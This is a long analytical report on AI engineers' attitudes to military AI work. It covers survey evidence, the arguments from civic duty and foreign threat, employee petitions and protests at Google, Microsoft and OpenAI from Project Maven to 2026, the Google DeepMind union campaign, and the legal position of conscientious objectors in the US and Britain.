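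The appeal to duty rests on the idea that in a democracy, voters choose the government and the government decides how to fight, so a supplier with a veto would be taking a decision that belongs to others. Amodei accepts most of this. He says that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. But applying the principle fully would mean supplying models for any lawful use, and Amodei refuses to supply them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

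The argument from duty to an elected government is also weaker for people who are not its citizens. Of the engineers in CSET's survey who reported their citizenship, 19 percent were not American, so they were being asked to serve a government they could not vote for. Even citizens can accept that the government has the right to decide something and still refuse to carry it out, just as a doctor can accept that lawmakers have the right to allow executions and still decline to give the injection.

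### What engineers make of foreign threats

Aiken and colleagues gave respondents a list of nine factors and asked which would make them more willing to work on a Pentagon AI project. Forty percent of those who already felt positive about such work chose an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries, but only 9 percent of those who felt negative did.

These percentages come from small groups. About 21 of the 53 positive respondents chose the threat, compared with about three of the 33 negative ones. The gap of about 30 points has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so it is probably real, at least among people willing to answer the survey. About 15 of the negative respondents said that a non-combat application would make them more willing, so what the Pentagon wants to build seems to matter far more to this group than who the adversary is.

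The threat therefore mostly motivates people the Pentagon had already persuaded. The comparison leaves out neutral respondents, whom the Pentagon would most need to persuade.

An appeal to civic duty may persuade a wider range of people than an appeal to the Pentagon's mission. When Aiken and colleagues asked about the benefits of Pentagon work, half of the respondents who viewed it positively chose advancing the Pentagon's mission, and none of those who viewed it negatively did. Civic duty was the only benefit for which the two groups did not differ significantly. But only 34 positive and 17 negative people answered, so a real gap of 25 percentage points could easily have failed to reach significance.

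Edwards reports that in the RAND survey, more than 75 percent of each group, including the Silicon Valley engineers, saw Russia and China as serious threats. Nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. Yet 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 60 percent hold both views, and they don't need to be persuaded that the foreign threat is real.

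Academic researchers appear less concerned about the rivalry with China, though the evidence is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" averaged 1.77, the lowest score, while most of the other issues scored about 2.5. The American public had rated it 2.52 in a 2018 survey. The average was 2.26 among researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates, 1.90 among those who had done so in the United States and 1.59 among those who had done so in Europe.

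A researcher who gave a low score may still accept the national security argument. The question was about reducing the risks of competition, which might matter little to someone who wanted the United States to win it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that some researchers think the risks are real but doubt that companies and governments can manage them.

The same survey's results on trust are easier to interpret. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape advanced AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, while the public rated theirs at 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, at 1.74 compared with 1.06. A researcher can fear China and still not trust the Pentagon with a powerful new tool, and the national security argument does not resolve that doubt.

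### How the public differs

Foreign competition seems to sway the general public more. In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty percent said yes and 39 percent said no. When Brookings added that adversaries were already developing it, 45 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. Opposition thus fell by more than a third, while 9 percent of CSET's negative respondents said a greater threat would make them more willing. The comparison is rough because agreeing that one's country should build something is much easier than agreeing to build it oneself.

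Later polling suggests the same. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at least 6. People who knew more about AI rated US leadership as more important but were no more concerned about China leading. If that also holds for people who build AI, technical knowledge by itself would not make them more concerned about China leading.

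*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in January 2026 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, and three were lethal, such as identifying targets for air strikes. The uses in each set varied in how much they left to the machine.

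In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses. Their least favorite was a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But average support for it fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper misstates the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) The public thus ranks military uses much as AI engineers do, though its dislike of autonomous weapons looks milder than that of the researchers, 58 percent of whom strongly opposed them.

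Of the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues examined, the belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for military AI as a whole. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the most benefit scored about 2.7 points higher than otherwise similar people who saw the least. The equivalent difference between the most and least hawkish people was about one point. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for military AI in general, although it did lower support for the autonomous weapon.

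People with little faith in the international order supported military AI slightly less than others did, the opposite of what we would expect if support came from fear of rivals in a lawless world. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their own country could not do without something so powerful. But they may simply have thought that AI matters a great deal, for good and ill. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

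### Ukraine and Gaza

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave supporters of military AI their best example, a democracy using drones to hold off a larger autocracy. Amodei calls the partially autonomous weapons used there "vital to the defense of democracy." One would expect the war to have made AI staff more willing to do military work.

No survey seems to have measured whether Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine changed AI researchers' attitudes to military work. Zhang and colleagues, CSET and RAND all finished their surveys before the invasion, and nobody has repeated them. The nine-country study provides indirect evidence from the public. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. The link was weak, with a difference of at most about 0.3 points between the least and most trusting people, and it did not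 appear in France or the United Kingdom. A single survey cannot show whether the invasion caused the link.

The war in Ukraine may have changed engineers' minds more by showing what military AI is for than by making Russia look more dangerous. An engineer who had associated the technology with drone strikes on suspected militants could now picture it defending a city. More than three-quarters of RAND's respondents already thought Russia was a serious threat in early 2021, so that belief did not have much room to spread.

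Gaza is a harder case for supporters of the argument to address, because Israel, whose army uses AI there, has an elected government and is an American ally. For engineers who believe that Israel's campaign has killed civilians on a large scale without justification, the claim that democracies should have the best AI does not settle whether to help. Hossam Nasr objected to Microsoft's role in Gaza because of how an army used the technology, and pointing to Russia or China would not answer that objection.

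It is not known how many AI staff share Nasr's view. The UCL survey took place in the summer of 2024, during the war in Gaza, but nothing in its published results shows an effect of the war on attitudes to military work. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about Gaza or survey people in Israel or Ukraine. Protests show that some people were angry enough to act, but not whether the average engineer's opinion changed. A randomized survey that varied only which army would use the software could give a better answer.

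### Does the argument feed the race it fears?

An old objection to arming against a rival is that the rival will arm in response. Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a weapon. If each would rather build it whatever the other does, engineers on one side who hold back give the other side an advantage. But each state might prefer not to build the weapon if it could be sure the other wouldn't. In that case, which political scientists call a security dilemma, both may build it only because they mistrust each other, and every visible step by one makes it harder for the other to stop.

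The Pentagon's plans give critics some support. According to The Cipher Brief, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy in January 2026 stating that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. That view gives both the Pentagon and Chinese officials who read the strategy a reason to cut testing short.

Amodei replies that the United States can slow its rival as well as speed itself up. He calls blocking sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important measure, and thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that other countries can join if they meet its standards, and to build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI.

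If the United States really is years ahead, it has time to test military systems properly. Those who favor speed answer that better models don't guarantee a military advantage. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief says that a three-month gap between models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting them to use. Critics can also ask how anyone can know that China would refuse a slowdown until someone seriously offers one. The disagreement is largely about the Chinese government's intentions, on which AI engineers have no special expertise.

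### Which uses does it justify?

People who accept every step of the argument, as Amodei does, still have to decide what to build. He would allow any use of AI for national defense unless it would make democracies "more like our autocratic adversaries." He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case, because they may be needed against an invader but could also let a handful of people command an army without anyone else's cooperation. He would ban their use at home and make their use accountable to courts and legislatures.

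Defenders of the duty version reply that elected officials should draw such lines, because voters cannot remove a chief executive. This argument is strong for decisions such as which country to defend, but weaker where the law has not kept up with the technology. Amodei notes that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. An engineer who refuses to build such a system is not overruling voters, who may never have considered it.

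Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has spoken out "very firmly against" military use of AI because he worries that military organizations "put duty before morality." An appeal to duty will not reassure someone who shares that worry.

National security professionals seem much more likely than engineers to think first about adversaries. Those surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) ranked adversaries' misuse of AI as the top threat to US national security. The engineers who object to military work mostly want to know how the Pentagon will use what they build. RAND drew a similar lesson from its own survey and suggested that the Pentagon consider telling Silicon Valley engineers more about how it intends to use AI. RAND also suggested more joint work against cyberattacks, which over 66 percent of every group it surveyed called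 a critical threat.

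## Employee petitions and protests since 2018

Since 2018, employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have written letters opposing military contracts, and some have occupied offices or tried to form a union. Google gave in to employees over Project Maven in 2018, and Microsoft partly gave in over an Israeli military unit in 2025. In the other large disputes, the companies went ahead with the work.

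### How a petition can move a company

A petition by itself does a company no harm, so it works only if management fears what may follow, such as resignations, slower work or bad press. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought that staff had never had very direct leverage, and could only point out a problem and raise "the cost to continue these controversial projects" until the projects were not worth it.

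That amounts to a comparison of costs. A company that cares only about money should give way when

S + D + B > V + P

where S is the expected cost of losing staff over the contract, D is the expected cost of delays, and B is the expected cost of bad publicity, including lost customers. V is what the contract is worth to the company, and P is any penalty for refusing it. V means profit rather than revenue, and it includes later contracts that the first one might help to win. The left side counts only costs that the company would avoid by giving way, so an engineer who was about to quit anyway doesn't count.

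The expected cost of losing staff is the number of employees who object, multiplied by the chance that each objector resigns and the cost of replacing one. A petition shows management the minimum number of objectors, but it is a poor guide to how likely they are to resign, because signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job.

Signatures are better evidence of commitment when signing is risky. If a company has recently fired protesters, 600 people who sign have probably thought harder about it than 600 who signed when nobody expected to be punished. A fall in the number of signers may therefore reflect fear as well as a change of opinion.

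The formula leaves out managers' own views. An executive who believes democracies need military AI may accept a loss to supply it, and one who already has doubts may welcome a reason to withdraw.

### Project Maven

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. Software developed under the contract searched drone video for "objects of interest" and flagged them for human analysts, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Google later said it had not meant the work for lethal purposes. Critics answered that the software could help the military aim drone strikes.

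Few people at Google knew about the contract at first. Google held it through another company, ECS Federal, on terms that prevented either side from announcing it alone, according to internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). The news came out in March 2018, and by early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology." South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018) reprinted the letter.

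The number of signers later passed 4,000, and at least a dozen people resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The signers included dozens of senior engineers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports that more than 90 academics published a letter in support.

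The signers made a business argument as well as a moral one. They warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent," as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

The contract's value is less clear. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff it was "only" for $9 million. In the leaked emails, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million. She added that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could also mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole program, in which case Google might have received half of that or a little more.

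By a rough estimate, the resignations alone would have nearly wiped out Google's profit on the first contract. The contract would have earned $5 million if Google kept a third of the revenue as profit. Replacing a dozen people would have cost $4.8 million, assuming $400,000 per engineer, about a year's pay at the rates Belfield collected.

But if Maven had grown to bring in $250 million a year, its profit would have been about $83 million a year. Offsetting that would have taken about 210 resignations a year, or about one signer in twenty. Management could not rule out that many resignations in the first year, but it had little reason to expect them every year.

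Black also called Maven "directly related" to a far larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), under which one company would run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. JEDI was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was hurrying Google through the security certification it would need for such work, which Black described as "priceless." On these numbers, losing staff would not by itself have justified giving up Maven if that also meant giving up JEDI.

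Publicity seems to have mattered more. Before the contract became public, Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, had warned colleagues that it would be "red meat to the media" and that Google should protect its image as a builder of humanistic AI. On June 1, 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

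The employees got less than they had asked for. Google finished the Maven contract instead of canceling it, and the AI principles it published that month ruled out weapons but not military work in general. Greene's division was still trying to win JEDI, a larger contract, when it gave up Maven, so management may have hoped to drop Maven without losing JEDI.

That October, Google also dropped out of JEDI. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, the company said it withdrew because it lacked some of the required security clearances and could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. The protest may thus have led Google to give up a chance at a contract hundreds of times larger than the one the staff had objected to, though the bid might have failed anyway because of the missing clearances.

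### Microsoft, JEDI and the army headset

Microsoft stayed in the competition for JEDI. In October 2018, some of its employees published an open letter asking it to withdraw. They quoted a Pentagon official who had said that JEDI "is truly about increasing the lethality of our department," as Scientific American reported. The letter was unsigned, so neither management nor the public could tell how many employees it came from.

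Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the bid but said the company would help objecting employees move to other projects. The offer also reduced the pressure on Microsoft, because an engineer who can transfer has less reason to resign. Most objectors in the surveys said they would avoid the project anyway.

Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019. The Pentagon canceled it in 2021 because of a long legal fight with Amazon, not because Microsoft's staff objected. It replaced JEDI with a $9 billion program, which it divided among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. By then, Google had returned to the business it had left four years earlier.

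In February 2019, more than 50 Microsoft employees signed the first version of a letter asking the company to stop developing weapons and cancel a $479 million army contract to adapt its HoloLens augmented reality headset for soldiers. The headset would overlay maps and targets on soldiers' view of the battlefield. The employees also complained that people who had worked on HoloLens, believing it was for architects and surgeons, had lost the chance to decide whether to help soldiers fight.

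Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. The contract continued, and in 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets for up to about $22 billion over ten years. After years of technical trouble, which delayed the headset far more than the letter did, Microsoft handed the program to the defense company Anduril in 2025.

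Others probably shared the signers' unease, since fewer than half of the people who read about a similar headset in CSET's experiment were willing to work on one.

### Contracts with Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October, more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon backed an open letter asking both companies to withdraw from the contract and cut ties with the Israeli military. They published it anonymously in The Guardian, saying they feared retaliation.

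Google has said that Nimbus serves ordinary government ministries and is not for classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons makers. When Israeli officials announced the project, they said its terms did not allow the companies to shut off services because of a boycott. If so, even a protest that persuaded Google's management to end services could have put the company in breach of contract, which adds to P.

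In April 2024, protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people, and a day later Pichai told staff that the office was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics," according to Fortune (2024). Google later fired more people and kept the contract.

Google would not have dismissed 28 staff over the Nimbus protest if it had been worried about losing a few dozen. Management evidently thought that tolerating the protest would do the company more harm, perhaps because it expected others to join in.

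Microsoft faced a similar campaign over its work for the Israeli military. The group No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end all such contracts. Microsoft fired several of the group's members for their protests, including Hossam Nasr, who had helped organize a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In May 2025, the company said it had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

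In August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review. On September 25, Microsoft president Brad Smith announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

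Smith credited the newspaper's reporting, not the protesters. The campaign had run for over a year without much visible effect, and Microsoft acted within two months of the article, so the reporting looks like the more immediate cause of its decision. But the reporters relied partly on leaked company documents and people inside Microsoft. Staff can therefore influence a company by giving information to reporters, even if it ignores their petitions.

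Microsoft also had relatively little to lose, because it could end some services to one unit without giving up the customer. The company already had a rule against what the unit was reported to be doing. If it had kept providing those services, its employees and other customers would have learned that it did not enforce the rule.

### The letters of 2026

By early 2026, refusing military work had become riskier. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose," and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, a finding that can bar a company from defense contracts. In 2018, a company that turned down a contract had lost little more than the contract. Anthropic's rivals could now see that the penalty for refusing might be very large.

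In February, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to The Next Web. Acting jointly was sensible because the Pentagon can turn to a rival if only one company refuses, which was a weakness of earlier petitions. If employees persuade every frontier lab to keep the same limits, the Pentagon has no other frontier lab to turn to, and each company risks less by refusing.

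The attempt failed almost immediately. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. xAI had agreed to similar terms.

In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They signed as individuals and included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Employees rarely go to court to defend a competitor. Unlike a petition, a brief puts expert arguments before a judge who can overrule the government. The brief did not oblige OpenAI or Google to do anything.

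OpenAI did make a concession, but only partly because of its staff. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deal led to dissent among employees, a boycott of ChatGPT by some customers and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI sells to hundreds of millions of people who can easily switch to another chatbot, so a public outcry can quickly cost it money. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, but the company kept the contract.

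On April 27, more than 580 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking the company to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number at over 600, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. More than 100 people at DeepMind had signed a separate letter opposing the use of their research or models for weapons.

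Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But Google cannot see what the military does with a model on a classified network, so the employees concluded that the company could not enforce any limit there. They demanded a complete refusal because they saw staying off those networks as the only way to avoid involvement in such uses.

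Google signed the deal within days. The letter may have come too late to matter. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* noted that, at about the same time, a news report said Google and the Pentagon had already reached an agreement. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signers grew to about 1,000 after the deal, but Google did not change its mind.

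### Why Maven was different

These disputes differed in many ways at once, as a comparison of the main ones shows.

| Dispute | Money involved | Did reporters reveal the work or its use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | $15 million over 18 months, with hopes of far more | Yes | Google did not renew |
| Microsoft, JEDI, 2018 | Up to $10 billion over ten years | No | Microsoft kept bidding and won |
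| Microsoft, army headset, 2019 | $479 million at first | No | The contract continued |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Only some details | The contract continued |
| Microsoft, Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | A small part of a larger account | Yes | Microsoft withdrew some services |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | Unclear, but with access to a large market | Yes | Google signed |

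The companies' responses fit a financial explanation well. The two that gave way had the least immediate revenue to lose, and none gave up a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Google's managers expected Maven to grow, but they could drop it without giving up a large existing business. By 2026, Google had spent years rebuilding its military business, and the Pentagon was asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars for autonomous systems.

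Outside reporting seems to help protests most when it reveals something embarrassing. Google's staff and the public learned of Maven from the news, and later leaks showed that Greene had played down its size. Microsoft's customers learned from a newspaper what an army was storing on the company's servers. The JEDI and headset contracts, by contrast, were public from the start, so reporters had no secret to expose. But exposure is not enough on its own, since the press revealed Google's negotiations in 2026 and Google signed anyway.

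Google has also made it harder for staff to organize. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company learned from that episode to crack down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to the magazine said some employees did not know about the 2026 letter because nobody at Google had discussed the deal with them.

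But closed mailing lists cannot be the whole explanation. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google employees, more than had signed against Maven, signed a petition for better job security, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). So staff could still gather thousands of signatures for a cause that affected them directly. The military letter drew between a seventh and a quarter as many signatures as the job petition. Employees may care less about military work than about their jobs, or they may think opposing it is riskier. The job petition probably also had longer to circulate.

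Fear of discipline has probably reduced the numbers too. The Next Web reported that a third of the April letter's signatories asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. Their fear was reasonable after the Nimbus dismissals, even though signing a letter is much milder than occupying an office. Layoffs across the industry have added to that fear.

Competition explains less than it seems to about why Google refused in 2018 but not in 2026. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms by 2026, but Google also had competitors in 2018. Amazon had competed for Maven and, by Black's account, already had some work connected with the project. Google's managers must have known in 2018 that another company would take their place. The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril within a year, and Palantir later became Maven's main supplier.

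Competitors changed the publicity. In 2018 Google drew nearly all the anger. In 2026 OpenAI had already drawn the worst of the criticism, and a Google spokeswoman could say that the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies serving national security. An employee who resigned in disgust would also have had fewer places to go, since almost every other large AI company had made the same choice.

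Apart from the number of signatures, the clearest change is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Even if the 2026 letter had drawn 4,000 names, Google would have had to weigh them against the risk of losing its government business. Six disputes are too few to show how much each explanation mattered, since there are at least as many possible explanations as disputes. Still, more signatures alone probably would not have changed Google's decision in 2026.

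### Do the signers speak for their colleagues?

Supporters of military contracts often reply that the signers are a small and unrepresentative minority. They are right that the minority is small. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the 4,000 who signed against Maven were just under 5 percent of the staff. Alphabet now has about 190,000 employees, so the first 600 signers of the April letter were 0.3 percent, and the later 1,000 were about 0.5 percent.

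Signers are also self-selected, since employees who approve of a contract have no letter to sign in its favor. Many of CSET's respondents were positive or neutral about Pentagon projects, so an executive could reasonably assume that many employees who didn't sign had no strong objection.

The organizers can reply that employees who didn't sign don't necessarily approve of military work either. Some never heard of the letter, and others were afraid to sign it. The signatures are a minimum count of objectors, and the true number could be several times higher. If about a quarter of Google's staff disliked military work, the same share as in CSET's survey, there would be over 45,000 objectors. This is only a rough guess because few people answered the survey.

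Company-wide percentages may also be the wrong measure. Most of Alphabet's employees do not build AI models, and a salesperson who signs is much less of a threat to the Gemini models than a scientist who trains them. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), which first reported the letter, described the signers as hundreds of AI researchers. If a few dozen of them would be very hard to replace, management has reason to worry about those few dozen, whatever other employees think.

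This reply explains the signers' bargaining power, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to decide. A handful of irreplaceable scientists could block a project that most of their colleagues, and most voters, wanted. People who object on moral grounds may not mind, since they don't think a majority can make it right to help kill civilians. Those who claim to speak for the workforce need better evidence than a petition, and a secret ballot would come closer to providing it.

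### The union at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London may soon hold such a ballot. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and sped up when Google signed the classified deal. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite, to represent them jointly. Recognition would oblige the company to bargain with the unions.

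The 98 percent covers only people who had already joined the CWU, and the union did not say how many there were. Google pointed out that employees in general had not voted. The union's members were likely to agree with one another, so the figure does not show what their colleagues thought.

The organizers want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to the CWU, the wider campaign would include protests and "research strikes," in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Such strikes would add to D, the cost of delay, which petitions have barely increased.

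Google rejected voluntary union recognition on May 19 but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Under British rules, the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could agree to extend that period, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition.

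The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to its human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who didn't. On November 12, the unions applied to the committee for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarized a report in WIRED.

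The ballot had not taken place by December 1, but the organizers expect it within months. By WIRED's count, about 1,000 people would be eligible to vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200 and says the union needs more votes for than against. The union hopes that over half the office will take part. If exactly half of the 1,200 voted, 301 votes would be enough to win, so a victory might leave doubt about what most of the staff want.

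Winning recognition would not give the unions a say over military contracts. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a company spokesperson said the unions had asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday." The unions' own petition lists the same three subjects. Google DeepMind now argues that the law limits bargaining to such matters. The company could choose to discuss its customers too, but the Central Arbitration Committee could not force it to.

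British law protects strikers in disputes about their employment, such as pay, working conditions and who does which tasks, but not in purely political disputes. A strike to make Google stop working for the Pentagon could therefore be unlawful. The right to refuse particular projects is closer to an ordinary employment matter, so it may be the organizers' most realistic demand. It would let objectors keep their jobs without working on projects they oppose, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

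The threat of staff leaving could give the union more influence. Staff told Steinhorn that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, that management worries about them leaving, and that the London office has had no layoffs in years. A union would also let objectors find one another without company mailing lists and make it harder for Google to single out any one of them. The organizers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy the method.

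Other unions are now recruiting at Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company agreed in November 2026 to let a third union, Prospect, into its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces. Many of Prospect's recruits may care more about layoffs than about work for the Pentagon.

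## Refusing and resigning on grounds of conscience

The union at Google DeepMind wants each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Few AI staff have this right, so an engineer who objects to military work usually has to rely on a sympathetic manager or leave. In 2026, at least five people resigned from Google or OpenAI and publicly gave military work as a reason, far fewer than had signed letters against it.

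### From declining a task to leaking documents

The easiest way to refuse on grounds of conscience is to ask for a different task. The objector loses little more than some goodwill, as long as the manager has other work to hand out. These requests happen in private, so nobody knows how common they are. An engineer whose whole team works for the military has to change teams instead, and may lose a promotion or years of specialized knowledge. In 2018, Microsoft offered to help its objectors make such moves.

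Neither option is much use to people who train general-purpose models, since they have no separate military task to decline.

Stopping work is riskier. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, began what Biddle calls a "personal sick-out" the day after Google's Pentagon deal in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday. She was still on leave when she left the company on October 20, nearly six months later, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Few people could take that much leave, and an employer can dismiss someone who stays at home without it.

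People who resign quietly give up their salary and often shares they have not yet received. They stay on good terms with future employers, but management may never learn why they left. Resigning publicly makes the reason clear but adds legal risk. Liguori spoke to the BBC even though she said her contract in principle bars her from criticizing Google "for the duration of my life," according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation.

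Disclosing information can be the riskiest form of protest. An employee who hands company documents to a reporter risks a lawsuit, and one who reveals classified information risks prison. Disclosure can also achieve more than resigning, as the leaks about Microsoft's work for an Israeli intelligence unit showed.

Which forms of refusal or resignation are hardest varies from person to person. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer, change status or leave the country. For that engineer, even a quiet resignation may be harder than a public one would be for a rich executive.

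### What the law protects

American law gives objectors little protection. Most employees work "at will," so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, including for refusing a lawful assignment. The main exception is religion. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless this causes undue hardship, and in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled that the hardship must be substantial. Federal guidelines count moral convictions as religious if people hold them as strongly as traditional religious views. A lifelong pacifist could therefore ask to leave a missile project with some hope of success. Someone who objects to one war or one contract would have a weaker case, because Title VII does not cover political opinions.

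In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Employment tribunals ask whether the belief is genuine, serious and coherent, whether it concerns a weighty aspect of human life, and whether it deserves respect in a democratic society. Pacifism very probably qualifies, but the view that Google should restore its 2018 AI principles probably does not, because tribunals distinguish beliefs from opinions about current affairs. Even a pacifist is not guaranteed an exemption from military work, since an employer may keep a rule that disadvantages believers if it is a proportionate way of meeting a legitimate business aim.

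Both countries also protect some whistleblowers. A US statute covers employees of defense contractors who report lawbreaking, gross waste or dangers to public safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers who report crimes or dangers to health, usually to their employer or a regulator, and it overrides contract terms that forbid such reports. These laws do little for someone who thinks a lawful contract is immoral, because that person has no wrongdoing of this kind to report. They also don't protect people who give classified material to a newspaper.

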